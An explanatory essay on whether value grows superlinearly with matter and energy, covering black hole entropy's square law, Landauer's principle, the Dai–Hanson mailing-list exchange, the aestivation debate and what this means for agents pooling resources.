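# Superlinear returns to physical resources and cooperation between agents

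## What does it mean for value to grow faster than material?

Returns to physical resources are superlinear if an agent with twice as much matter and energy can achieve more than twice as much. People reasoning about the far future usually count the stars or galaxies within reach, estimate what one of them could support, and multiply. This assumes that each further unit of *material* (the matter and energy an agent controls, measured here as mass) counts for as much as the last. The assumption matters most when several parties hold the material. Two owners lose nothing by keeping their stocks apart if value is proportional to material, but if returns are superlinear, they can get more by combining them, and they then have a surplus to bargain or fight over.

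Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, wrote a post about how the owners of some matter might fairly divide the negentropy of a shared black hole (negentropy is, roughly, the room left for useful activity). Several readers found the example needlessly exotic. Dai replied in a 2009 comment that it was in some sense an obvious default, and that people might overlook it because of "a bias towards thinking that value scales linearly with material". He offered no evidence for the bias, and one of his caveats was that the value somebody creates by using up negentropy might not be proportional to the amount used.

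### Growth curves and superadditivity

Let v(m) be the value an agent gets from an amount m of material. The simplest family of curves is v(m) = m^p, where p is the scaling exponent. Growth is linear when p = 1, sublinear when p is below 1, and superlinear when p is above 1. Doubling m multiplies v by 2^p, regardless of the starting amount.

| Exponent p | Doubling m multiplies v by | Stocks of 6 and 4, held apart | The same stocks combined |
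|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4.45 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 52 | 100 |

Small changes in p make an enormous difference at cosmic scale. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a paper about how hard a near-ideal future would be to reach, puts the number of galaxies that humanity could ever affect at 20 billion. On a linear view, then, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. With p = 0.5 the same society would achieve about one part in 140,000, and with p = 2 about one part in 4 × 10^20. (The last figure treats all the galaxies as a single stock, which distance may well rule out.)

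Few real relations follow one power law at every size, but an exponent can still describe a relation over a limited range. Within that range, p is the percentage by which v rises when m rises by one per cent. A relation can be superlinear for small stocks and linear for large ones, so anyone who claims superlinear returns should say where they start and stop.

The last two columns of the table illustrate *superadditivity*, which means that a whole yields more than its parts held separately, or v(a + b) > v(a) + v(b). The standard mathematical definition also allows equality. Any exponent p above 1 guarantees superadditivity. Suppose one owner has a fraction x of the total and the other has 1 − x. Raising a fraction between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller, so x^p + (1 − x)^p is less than x + (1 − x), which is 1. Multiplying both sides by (a + b)^p gives a^p + b^p < (a + b)^p. At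 p = 2 the surplus is 2ab, or 48 for stocks of 6 and 4. At exponents below 1 the inequality reverses, and combining the stocks reduces output.

A fixed overhead can also produce superadditivity. If every separate operation uses up one unit of material before it produces anything, stocks of 6 and 4 yield 5 + 3 = 8 when used separately and 9 when combined. Combining them saves one unit however large the stocks are, whereas the 2ab surplus from quadratic returns grows with both stocks. Evidence that combining helps is therefore weak evidence for a high exponent.

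Owners may fail to collect a surplus even when cooperation would produce one. Cooperative game theory studies which groups will form and how they will divide what they produce when players can make binding agreements, for instance through enforceable contracts. Non-cooperative game theory studies players who cannot make binding agreements, so an agreement lasts only while each party does best by keeping it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the second situation with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Together they could catch a deer, worth 2 to each. Either can catch a hare alone, worth 1, but a hunter who waits for the deer while the other chases a hare gets nothing. Both would prefer the deer, but a hunter who doubts her partner has reason to settle for the hare.

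### Entropy, negentropy and the cost of erasing a bit

The main physical argument for a superlinear relation relies on entropy. A system's entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit its outward description. Counted in bits, it is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the actual arrangement. A well-shuffled pack of 52 cards has an entropy of about 226 bits, and a pack known to be in factory order has none. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. A person can sort a shuffled pack, but their muscles and the air in the room gain at least as much entropy as the cards lose.

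*Negentropy* is the gap between a system's present entropy and the maximum it could have. The sorted pack has 226 bits of it. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, treat negentropy as the basic resource a civilization uses up, with each bit of it erasing one bit of error. Their example of a store of negentropy is a pair of bodies at different temperatures. Until the temperatures are equal, heat flowing from the hotter body to the colder one can drive an engine that clears a computer's memory. A kilogram of water at 77 °C and another at 17 °C could in principle power about 4 × 10^24 erasures before both settled at 47 °C.

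Erasing a bit raises the entropy of its surroundings. A box with a partition down the middle can store one bit in the position of a single molecule, with left for 0 and right for 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 without first looking at it, which can be done by pulling out the partition and sliding a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. Two possible starting states have then become one. The laws of motion never merge two distinct states of a closed system, so the difference between them must survive outside the box, for instance in the motion of the surrounding air molecules. The entropy there rises by at least k ln 2, which is one bit in physical units (k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin). This is Landauer's principle, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961.

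The better-known version of the principle, which gives the minimum energy needed, takes one more step. If the entropy leaves as heat into surroundings at temperature T, then by the definition of temperature the heat must be at least kT ln 2, and that energy has to be supplied. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit, or some 23 billionths of a joule to clear a terabyte. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) puts the consumption of present-day computers at about a billion times the minimum. The minimum is too small to matter to anyone's electricity bill, but experimenters have come close to it. In 2016 one group flipped a magnetic bit using 44 per cent more energy than the minimum.

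The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the place where the heat goes, so a cold place to put the heat is valuable. Dai (1997), in *the ultimate refrigerator*, a message to an online mailing list, compared the background radiation that fills space with a black hole of the Sun's mass. Erasing a bit takes at least 2.87 × 10^−23 joules with the background radiation, which is at about 3 kelvin, and he estimated about 10^−31 joules with the black hole. A more exact temperature for the black hole brings the figure closer to 6 × 10^−31 joules, which is still tens of millions of times less than with the background radiation.

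Erasing information usually releases heat, but Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, states the principle in terms of entropy and points out that a machine can instead export entropy by scrambling something nearby. For example, it can swap a random bit in its working memory for a blank one from an unused tape, which clears the memory but uses up the blank. He also stresses that this requirement applies to discarding information. A computation that never discards any can in principle dissipate arbitrarily little energy per step if it runs slowly enough.

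The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton object that the principle is not independent of the second law, so physicists cannot use it to explain why an imaginary demon that sorts molecules could not break that law. Bennett thinks this is the best of the objections and grants that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. This does not affect the question of superlinear returns, because a limit on how many bits a civilization can erase requires only the second law and a figure for the most entropy its material can hold.

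That figure depends on what the material may turn into. Gas sealed in a tank has a different maximum from the same gas when it is free to expand or collapse. In *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, Dai (1998) repeated an observation by the economist Robin Hanson, who co-wrote the 2019 comment, that the maximum is proportional to mass for most ordinary matter but to the square of the mass for a black hole.

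### Three links between material and value

Even if the square law is right, twice the material is not necessarily four times as valuable. Three separate relations connect an amount of material to its value to someone, and discussions of the subject often conflate them.

Material gives an agent *capacity*, meaning what the material makes physically possible, such as the number of bits the agent can erase, before anyone has put a value on it. The agent then uses this capacity to make things, such as computations or minds. Bennett and colleagues note that their accounting applies equally to a civilization that wants to push matter into particular shapes, as in a galactic-scale art project, where friction takes the place of computing errors. Finally, some agent values the things made, and different agents may value the same things differently.

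Any of these relations can be curved. A simulation that needs a minimum amount of memory cannot run with less, so the step from capacity to products is steep at that point. A second copy of a finished proof adds little to the first, so there the same step is shallow. In the step from products to value, a person who wants as many happy lives as possible may value the billionth as much as the first, while a person who wants a comfortable home will stop caring about additional products long before the billionth.

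If the relations between material, capacity, products and value are all power laws, their exponents multiply. For example, if capacity grows as the square of material, products grow in proportion to capacity, and an agent values products by their square root, the overall exponent is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. This agent values material linearly even though capacity grows superlinearly with material. Dai's caveat about value and negentropy allows for such cases.

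Whether combining stocks helps anyone also depends on which step between material and value is superlinear. Suppose two owners have 5 units of material each. If capacity is the square of material and every later step is proportional, each owner has a capacity of 25 alone. Together they have 100, and an even split gives each of them 50. If instead capacity is proportional to material and each owner's valuation is the square of what he or she receives, each values a holding of 5 at 25 alone. Together they have 10, an even split returns 5 to each, and each still values that share at 25. The overall exponent is 2 in both cases, but in the second an owner can gain only by getting more than half, at the other's expense.

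Adding up value across owners is also difficult. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the numbers game theorists assign to outcomes rank them for one player at a time, and that standard theory attaches no meaning to comparing one player's numbers with another's. Saying that owners have more value together than apart therefore requires a further assumption about how to compare them. Saying that they have more capacity doesn't, because erasable bits are the same for everyone.

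Forethought sorts moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with resources, a definition that covers all three relations at once. It sets superlinear views aside as "very implausible". That may be right about how anyone should value lives or experiences, but it cannot settle the physical question of how many minds a given mass can support. Someone who counts every mind equally has a linear view of minds, but if the number of minds a quantity of matter could support grew as the square of its mass, that person would value matter superlinearly. Forethought also observes that on linear views, and only on those, each parcel of resources contributes to the total independently of the rest. Under a square law for capacity, what a tonne of matter added would depend on how much other matter it joined.

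## Why does a black hole's capacity for entropy grow with the square of its mass?

A black hole is a region where mass is so concentrated that nothing inside, not even light, can get out. Its boundary, the event horizon, is a sphere of radius 2GM/c² if the hole has no rotation and no electric charge, where M is the hole's mass, G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For the mass of the Sun, the radius is about 3 kilometres. Doubling the mass doubles the radius and quadruples the horizon's area. The physical argument for superlinear returns depends on a connection between that area and entropy.

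In 1972, the physicist John Wheeler asked his student Jacob Bekenstein what would happen if he dropped his tea into a passing black hole (Carlip 2014, *Black Hole Thermodynamics*). The tea and its entropy would disappear, leaving only a slightly heavier hole, and total entropy would seem to have fallen. To save the second law, Bekenstein needed a property of the hole that could only increase. Mass would not work, because a rotating hole can lose mass as it slows down. But Stephen Hawking had just proved the *area theorem*, which states that the horizon's area never shrinks under classical general relativity. Bekenstein then proposed an entropy proportional to that area, a step that *Introduction to Black Hole Thermodynamics* (Witten 2024) describes as fairly natural.

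The proposal had an awkward consequence. A body with both energy and a finite entropy must have a temperature, and warm bodies radiate, whereas a classical black hole only absorbs. In 1974 Hawking showed that quantum effects make every black hole radiate after all, at what physicists now call the Hawking temperature:

T = ħc³ / 8πGMk

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The mass is in the denominator, so heavier holes are colder. Carlip gives a rough argument for this. Quantum theory allows a pair of particles to appear in empty space, one with positive energy and one with negative, if the pair vanishes quickly enough. Near a horizon, the negative-energy particle can fall in before the pair has to vanish, and its partner can then escape. The partner loses energy as it climbs away, and far from the hole it has an energy of about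 ħc³/GM, however close to the horizon the pair started.

Nobody has observed this radiation from an actual black hole. The known holes are far colder than the background radiation, which drowns out anything they emit. Physicists accept the formulas because they have derived them in many independent ways from different assumptions. Witten adds that the quantum states which the entropy presumably counts remain poorly understood, except in a special class of holes. But a civilization's entropy accounting requires only the *generalized second law*, under which the total entropy of black holes and everything outside them does not fall. So the entropy outside can drop by at most as much as the holes' entropy rises.

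### From the temperature to the square law

The entropy formula follows from the temperature formula in a few lines, and *A Concise Course in String Theory* (2022) takes the same route. By the definition of temperature, a small amount of heat Q absorbed at temperature T adds entropy Q/T. A hole that gains a small mass dM gains energy c²dM, so its entropy rises by

dS = c²dM / T = (8πGk/ħc) M dM

Each new kilogram adds entropy in proportion to the mass already there. Adding up M dM from zero to M gives M²/2, and therefore

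S = 4πGkM² / ħc

The first half of a black hole's mass contributes a quarter of its entropy and the second half contributes three quarters. Strictly, adding up these contributions gives the entropy only up to an unknown constant. Carlip mentions that Pretorius and colleagues devised an idealized process that forms a black hole reversibly with exactly the summed entropy, which strongly suggests that the constant is zero.

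A calculation by Witten helps explain physically why a heavier hole gains more entropy from each joule. He compares the entropy a hole gains by absorbing thermal radiation with the entropy lost outside. For radiation of short wavelength, the hole gains far more than the outside loses. The gain and loss are equal when the typical wavelength is about the size of the hole, so radiation of that wavelength delivers the most entropy for its energy. A hole twice as heavy is twice as wide, so the gain and loss match at twice the wavelength. Each photon then has half the energy, and a joule of radiation carries in twice as much entropy.

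A black hole cools as it absorbs energy, so each further joule adds more entropy than the last. Most heat sinks, such as a bucket of cold water, warm up as they absorb heat, so each further joule adds less.

| Mass of the hole | Hawking temperature | Entropy, in units of k | Least energy to erase a bit | Entropy gained per kilogram added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10^22 kg (0.6 Moons) | 2.7 K | 5 × 10^61 | 2.6 × 10^−23 J | 3 × 10^39 bits |
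| 1 Sun | 6.2 × 10^−8 K | 1.0 × 10^77 | 5.9 × 10^−31 J | 1.5 × 10^47 bits |
| 4 million Suns | 1.5 × 10^−14 K | 1.7 × 10^90 | 1.5 × 10^−37 J | 6 × 10^53 bits |

The first row describes a black hole as warm as today's background radiation, which absorbs as much energy as it emits. A lighter hole would emit more than it absorbs. The last row describes a hole with roughly the mass of the one at the centre of the Milky Way. The energy needed for erasure differs by a factor of about 44 million between the first two rows.

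*Life under a black sun* (Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala, 2016) describes a hypothetical planet whose inhabitants live off this difference in temperature. They draw energy from the background radiation and send their waste heat to a black hole, whereas life on Earth takes in energy from a hot Sun and sheds waste heat to a cold sky. The arrangement works until cosmic expansion cools the background below the hole's temperature.

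### Ordinary matter

The entropy of ordinary matter is roughly proportional to the amount of matter. Suppose a tank of gas has W possible microscopic arrangements. Two separate tanks of the same gas have W × W arrangements between them, because any arrangement of one can occur with any arrangement of the other. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements, so it doubles. Opening a valve between the tanks barely changes the total entropy.

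Witten puts the entropy of a solar-mass black hole at about 10^18 times that of the actual Sun. (*Black-Hole Entropy*, a set of physics notes from the University of Mississippi, rounds the Sun's entropy to 10^58 k, which makes the ratio 10^19.) This comparison somewhat understates ordinary matter's capacity for entropy, since the Sun is nowhere near its maximum. Converting the Sun's entire mass into radiation as cold as today's cosmic background would produce an entropy of about 6 × 10^69 k, far more than the Sun's but still some 17 million times less than the black hole's. The radiation would also fill a sphere about 11,000 light-years in radius, whereas the black hole's radius is 3 kilometres. Its entropy would still grow only linearly with mass, so converting two Suns in this way would give twice as much.

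A black hole's entropy grows as the square of its mass, while the volume inside a sphere the size of its horizon grows as the cube. Entropy therefore grows faster than mass but more slowly than volume, which is consistent with the hole's entropy often being described as surprisingly small. Carlip notes that it grows with the area of the horizon, whereas ordinary entropy grows with volume, which suggests that a hole has far fewer independent parts than its size would lead one to expect. For owners of material, the relevant comparison is with mass, because mass is what they have to give up.

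### The 1997 exchange

The idea of using black holes in this way developed in December 1997 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Dai began the discussion by proposing that an advanced civilization should use them as refrigerators for its computers. It could build an insulating shell around a hole and let everything inside cool to the hole's temperature, or orbit the hole with its radiators pointed inwards and its other side insulated. (His formula for the temperature has 16π where the standard one has 8π.) He reasoned that if nothing else cools matter so well, advanced civilizations should live near black holes and be very hard to detect, because they would give off almost no radiation. Anders Sandberg, another list member, liked the idea but worried that specks of dust could fall in and release bursts of radiation.

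Hanson thought the analysis was confused. He replied that erasing a bit creates one bit of entropy at any temperature: "Negentropy is the real resource; not free energy." (Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, given the temperature of its surroundings.) He agreed that civilizations would want black holes, but because their capacity for entropy grows with the square of their mass, not because they are cold. His main reservation was that black holes absorb heat very slowly.

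Dai accepted that a civilization ultimately cares about negentropy, but replied that free energy is a real resource too. A civilization with free energy F and a sink at temperature T can obtain at most F/T of negentropy, so the same amount of energy can yield more negentropy if the sink is colder.

Hanson then argued by contradiction that erasing bits can't take less energy at lower temperatures. If it did, somebody could erase bits at a low temperature, run the process backwards at a high temperature, and end each cycle with more usable energy, which would be a perpetual motion machine. Dai pointed out that this cycle is a heat engine, which stops once it has warmed the cold side and cooled the hot side to the same temperature. He made an exception for black holes, which get colder as they absorb heat.

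The disagreement ended in January 1998, when Hanson observed that whatever a civilization could do by erasing bits somewhere cold, it could also do by erasing them somewhere warm and using a heat engine to carry free energy between the two places. For example, a computer at the background temperature, near a black hole of the Sun's mass, can erase a bit using 2.6 × 10^−23 joules and pass the waste heat to an ideal engine that runs between the computer and the hole. The engine turns all but one part in 44 million of that heat back into work. The remaining 5.9 × 10^−31 joules goes into the hole, and is exactly the energy needed to erase the bit at the hole's own temperature. The saving therefore comes from having a cold sink, and cooling the computer as well would not increase it.

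Dai agreed, adding that moving information might be more convenient than moving energy. He also remarked that the quadratic entropy makes black holes so cold. He and Hanson had started from the same fact, since the low temperature and the square law can each be derived from the other. Counting entropy, as Hanson did, is safer for analyzing pooling, because the energy needed to erase a bit depends on the sink, while the entropy added to the sink does not.

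Dai ended by asking whether some arrangement of matter other than a black hole, of reasonable volume, could also have a maximum entropy proportional to the square of its mass. It could serve as a memory so large that nobody would ever need to erase anything. Thermal radiation is a partial answer. Its entropy is proportional to V^(1/4) E^(3/4), where V is the volume and E the energy. If the volume grows in proportion to the energy, so does the entropy. If the container's radius grows in proportion to the energy, as a black hole's horizon does, the volume grows as E^3 and the entropy as E^1.5. That is superlinear, but the entropy is small. A solar mass of radiation in a container barely large enough to avoid collapse would have an entropy of very roughly 10^57 k, less than the Sun already has.

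### Throwing matter in erases nothing

The entropy a black hole already has is useless to a civilization because that capacity is already filled. Only further growth makes room for more entropy, and the civilization benefits from that growth only if its own entropy falls in exchange.

If a one-kilogram brick falls into a black hole of the Sun's mass, the hole's entropy rises by about 1.5 × 10^47 bits. The brick carried in only about 10^26 bits, so the fall itself created nearly all of the increase. The generalized second law would have allowed the total entropy to stay level, but the brick's owner wasted the opportunity by dropping it in without using the hole's added capacity to erase any computer's memory.

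To use the opportunity, the owner has to send in as much unwanted entropy as possible with each joule. A radiator at the background temperature does much better than a brick, but its heat still carries only one forty-four-millionth of the entropy that the hole gains from it. Full use would require converting the brick entirely into energy, using the energy for work, and passing the waste heat to the hole at barely above the hole's own temperature. Nobody knows how to convert ordinary matter so completely, and even fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy. The one-for-one exchange rate that Bennett and colleagues use also assumes a reversible transfer, which creates no new entropy. The square law is therefore an upper limit, and an inefficient civilization could fall short of it by many orders of magnitude.

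### Merging two equal holes

Suppose a black hole of mass 1 has 1 unit of entropy. Two owners who each turn a mass of 1 into a black hole can together dispose of at most 2 units of entropy. If they instead build a single black hole of mass 2, they can dispose of up to 4 units.

This assumes that no mass escapes. When two black holes orbit each other and merge, they give off gravitational waves, ripples in space that carry energy away, so the final hole is lighter than the originals combined. If a fraction f of the total mass is lost, the merged hole has 4(1 − f)² times the entropy of each original.

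| Share of mass lost | Entropy of the merged hole | Gain over two separate holes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 5% | 3.61 | 1.61 |
| 10% | 3.24 | 1.24 |
| 20% | 2.56 | 0.56 |
| 29.3% | 2 | 0 |

Two similar holes with little spin typically lose about 5 per cent of their mass when they merge, which reduces the owners' gain by about a fifth. The last row shows the most that any such merger can lose. By the area theorem, the final horizon must be at least as large as the two original horizons together, so the final mass squared must be at least 1 + 1. The final mass is then at least √2, or 1.414, so at most 0.586 of the original 2 (29.3 per cent) can escape. A merger can therefore never leave less entropy than the separate holes had.

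Rotation reduces the gain further, from 3.61 to about 3.1. Two holes that spiral together leave a remnant spinning at around 70 per cent of the maximum rate, and a spinning hole has a smaller horizon than a non-spinning one of the same mass. A deliberate head-on collision would avoid the spin and lose well under 1 per cent of the mass.

Astronomers have tested the theorem on a merger. *GW250114*, a 2025 paper by the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, which run gravitational-wave detectors, analyses a collision between black holes of about 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses. The remnant's horizon had a larger area than the two original horizons combined, as the theorem requires. The squares of the two original masses add up to about 2,170, while the square of their combined mass is about 4,330, or 3,910 after a 5 per cent loss of mass. The observation supports the claim about area but doesn't directly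 test the further claim that area measures entropy, for which the evidence is still theoretical.

Owners who have built two holes cannot obtain the gain by simply letting them collide, because the collision creates the extra entropy without erasing anyone's memory, as the brick's fall did. In principle, they could merge the holes so gently that the total area stayed at 2 units. They could then capture 29.3 per cent of the combined mass as energy, use it, and feed the waste heat to the merged hole until its entropy reached 4. Catching that energy would be extremely hard, since gravitational waves pass through matter almost undisturbed. Combining the material before building any holes would be far easier.

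### Feeding a small mass to a large hole

Most owners of matter would be small beside the black holes that already exist. If an owner adds a mass m to a hole of mass M, the square of the mass rises by

(M + m)² − M² = 2Mm + m²

When m is much smaller than M, the second term is negligible and the gain is about 2Mm. Witten gives the same result in physical units. A black hole that absorbs a small energy E gains entropy 8πGME, with c, ħ and k set to 1.

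Added mass yields more entropy when the black hole's mass, M, is already large. If the Earth were turned into a black hole, it would have a radius of 9 millimetres and an entropy of about 1.4 × 10^66 bits. Adding the same mass to the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would raise that hole's entropy by about 3.6 × 10^78 bits, nearly three trillion times as much.

The return on each added unit is also nearly constant. If a hole has mass M = 1,000, an owner who adds 1 unit raises M² by 2,001, and an owner who adds 2 units raises it by 4,004. Doubling the contribution therefore doubles the increase, to within about 0.05 per cent. Although the hole's capacity grows quadratically, a small owner with access to it gets practically linear returns.

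This weakens the case for small owners to pool with one another. Without a natural hole, two owners with 1 unit each have a combined ceiling of 2 if they stay apart and 4 if they pool, so pooling doubles their ceiling. If each can instead use a separate natural hole of mass 1,000, together they add 4,002 to the ceiling, and sharing one hole raises that to only 4,004, a difference of about 0.05%. Each owner mainly needs access to a large hole, and anyone able to deny that access controls nearly all of the gain.

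The entropy gained per kilogram stays constant only while everyone's contributions together are small compared with the hole. When they are larger, each owner's contribution raises the return on everyone else's. The stars of the Milky Way have more than 10,000 times the mass of the hole at its centre. If their owners fed them in one after another, and the hole could grow that large, the last kilogram would add more than 10,000 times as much entropy as the first.

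## Is disposing of entropy what limits a civilization?

The square law gives owners a reason to pool only if they run out of room for entropy before something else, such as energy, machinery or time. A published dispute about this began with the question of why nobody has seen any aliens. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that old civilizations have gathered their resources and gone to sleep until the universe is colder, when each joule will allow more computation. They call this aestivation, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

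### The case for waiting

Sandberg and colleagues start from Landauer's principle and assume that a civilization will release its waste heat into the background radiation. Cosmic expansion is cooling that radiation from 2.7 K today towards a final temperature of about 10^−30 K, which it will reach in some 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. They estimate that converting the Earth's mass to energy at that time would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today.

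The paper treats computation as a fair measure of how much a civilization could achieve on almost any goal, not as every civilization's final aim. It adds that the value produced might even rise superlinearly with resources, but its energy accounting is linear. At a given background temperature, a kilogram of matter converted to energy powers the same number of erasures however much other matter its owner has. That number is about 3 × 10^39 today and about 3.5 × 10^69 at the final temperature. A footnote mentions black holes as a sink, since large ones are currently colder than the sky. A hole of a billion solar masses will be warmer than the sky after 520 billion years.

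### The reply: one bit of negentropy for one bit of error

Bennett and colleagues summarized Sandberg's argument, in terms he confirmed were fair, and traced the 10^30 gain to a hidden assumption. To find it, they built a model in which waiting does help. In it, a memory tape starts blank and slowly fills with random bits as computers make errors. A store supplies energy as work but cannot take in appreciable entropy. An infinitely large bath cools over time on a schedule nobody controls. An erasing machine uses work from the store to move entropy from the tape into the bath.

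The tape's entropy can only go into the bath, so Landauer's principle applies with T as the bath's temperature. Stored energy E is enough for at most E/(kT ln 2) erasures, so the civilization gets the most erasures by waiting until T is as low as it will get.

*Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* gives a raised weight, a charged battery and a tank of gas as examples of what the sleeping aliens would be saving. A raised weight comes close to a store that provides work and absorbs no entropy, but such a store is unusual. Most of the universe consists of things that are out of equilibrium with one another and can absorb entropy themselves.

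If the store is instead two bodies at different temperatures, like the two kilograms of water described earlier, an engine between them can move entropy from the tape into the colder body. The number of erasures it can power is the store's negentropy in bits, (S_max − S)/(k ln 2), where S is the store's initial entropy and S_max is the most entropy it can have with the same energy. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so the civilization gets as many erasures now as it would in a trillion years.

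Waiting does help once everything in the store has reached a single temperature. All that remains to exploit then is the difference between the store and the cooling bath. If the store has heat capacity C and is r times as hot as the bath, it can power

N = (C / k ln 2) × (r − 1 − ln r)

erasures before the two reach the same temperature. Suppose they start out equally warm and the bath then cools to a quarter of its initial temperature. A civilization that waits until the end and runs its engine once gets 1.61 units of erasure (one unit is C/k ln 2). If it also runs the engine when the bath has cooled by half, it gets only 0.61 in total. Four equal stages yield 0.27, and a civilization that exploits every difference as soon as it appears gets nothing, because the yield from a small difference is proportional to its square.

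Even then, the civilization can stay active while any unused matter remains. With a little insulating material, it can enclose some of the background radiation to make a second reservoir at a different temperature from the rest. An engine running between the two can power more erasures. The civilization keeps control of entropy that goes into the enclosed radiation and can reverse the transfer later, which it cannot do with entropy released to the open sky. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting gains nothing until a civilization controls all accessible matter and has used it up. Until then, it has an added reason to seize more matter, even matter that is inert and at equilibrium.

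The reply seems right about the thermodynamics, although it assumes perfectly reversible engines and leaves out the limits of insulation and the slowing of heat exchange as the background thins. It also changes what counts as waste. Sandberg and colleagues regard starlight as a minor loss, since a typical star radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass. If negentropy is the basic resource, however, it is lost whenever heat flows unused from hot stars into a cold sky.

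The dispute matters for pooling because the choice of sink determines the scaling exponent. If all entropy goes to the sky, the number of erasures is proportional to mass. If it goes into the civilization's own material, the limit is S_max, which grows as the square of the mass if the material may become a black hole. Bennett and colleagues do not work out that case. (The state of exhaustion at which they say waiting begins to pay is explicitly a non-gravitational one.)

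A civilization that waited long enough for the sky to cool could still erase more bits per unit of energy by sending its heat there than by sending it into a black hole. A kilogram's worth of energy erases 3.5 × 10^69 bits at the final background temperature, compared with 6 × 10^53 if the heat goes into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. A black hole would need about 2 × 10^22 solar masses to be as cold as the final sky. A civilization that used a smaller hole first could still get the later gain, because the hole will return its energy as Hawking radiation once the sky is colder than the hole. For the hole at the centre of the Milky Way, that would take around 10^87 years.

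### What reversible computing saves

Computers can also produce less entropy. An ordinary AND gate turns four possible pairs of inputs into two possible outputs, so an output of 0 doesn't determine the inputs, and the lost information becomes entropy. A reversible computer instead keeps every intermediate result. When it has the answer, it copies the answer into a blank register and then retraces its steps, which returns its working memory to the original state. *The Classification of Reversible Bit Operations* (2015) explains that retracing the steps is essential because scratch bits that still depend on the input, called garbage, leak entropy into the surroundings.

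Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilization still needs energy to obtain blank memory, at kT ln 2 per bit, and to correct errors. Heat can push a stored bit over the barrier between 0 and 1, or the bit can tunnel through it. To correct the error, the machine has to turn two possible states, the correct one and the corrupted one, into one. It can postpone the energy use by moving the error to a spare bit, but it must erase that bit before using it again.

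No design avoids this completely. In *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues (1996) studied reversible circuits in which the bit on each wire has a fixed chance of flipping at each step and all the inputs are present at the start. They proved that the number of components such a circuit needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. A long computation therefore needs a steady supply of fresh bits.

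How long a quantum computer can run without fresh bits also depends on the kind of noise. *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs* (2026) summarizes a classification of such computers by Ben-Or, Gottesman and Hassidim. If the noise scrambles the computer's quantum bits at random, it can run only for a logarithmic time. If the quantum bits instead lose energy to cold surroundings, it can run for a time exponential in their number, because idle ones relax into blanks. The computer still needs an entropy sink, which the cold surroundings provide.

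How much entropy error correction produces depends on the error rate. According to *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic*, correcting n bits that each hold H bits of entropy requires only nH blank bits. For a million bits, of which one in a thousand has flipped at random, about 11,400 blank bits are enough. But once each error-corrected operation produces 1.5 bits of entropy, a reversible machine has no advantage over one with ordinary irreversible gates.

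If each operation causes a fixed average number of erasures, reversible computing multiplies the number of operations a civilization can perform by a constant and leaves the exponent at 2. But a civilization might make errors rarer by building sturdier bits. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that heavy bits in a cold universe would almost never tunnel. A civilization with such bits might run out of memory before it ran out of capacity to dispose of entropy. Memory made of ordinary matter grows only in proportion to mass.

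Running computers slowly also saves entropy, up to a point. Bennett and colleagues note that driving a computation forward causes a kind of friction, which produces entropy in inverse proportion to the time each operation takes. Errors build up at a constant rate, so an operation that takes a time τ produces a/τ + bτ of entropy in total, where a and b depend on the hardware. This total is lowest when τ = √(a/b). A civilization short of negentropy would run its computers at this speed, while one short of computers would run them faster and accept the extra entropy.

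Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, expresses the entropy limit as a rate. The rate at which a civilization disposes of entropy, divided by k ln 2, is the most operations it can perform per second that set something to a chosen state regardless of its previous state. These operations include resetting a bit and placing an atom taken from a vapour. The entropy can leave as heat, or it can go into another conserved quantity, such as the spins of particles, or into a stock of orderly matter.

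### How fast a black hole can take in heat

A radiator at temperature T that gives off heat Q sheds Q/T of entropy, no matter how cold the hole receiving it is. If the heat leaves as thermal radiation, the entropy is 4/3 as large (Wright, 2023, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*), but this doesn't affect the scaling. A civilization therefore gets the full benefit of the square law only if its radiator is barely warmer than the hole.

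Such a cold radiator is extremely slow. Opatrný and colleagues imagine a shell around a black hole that radiates inwards. The hole bends passing light towards itself and absorbs as much as a surface of area 108πG²M²/c⁴ would, so the power it takes in from a shell at temperature T is

P = σT⁴ × 108πG²M²/c⁴

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^−8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. For a hole of the Sun's mass the area is about 740 square kilometres. At the temperature of today's sky the hole would absorb some 2.3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle uses. Opatrný and colleagues calculate that a shell living off the difference between that sky and the hole could extract at most 250 watts of useful work.

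If the radiator is near the Hawking temperature, which is proportional to 1/M for a black hole of mass M, T⁴ falls as M^−4. The hole's absorbing area grows as M², so the power falls as M^−2. The energy in a mass comparable to the hole's grows as M, so the time needed to deliver it grows as M³. For one solar mass, that time is around 10^67 years.

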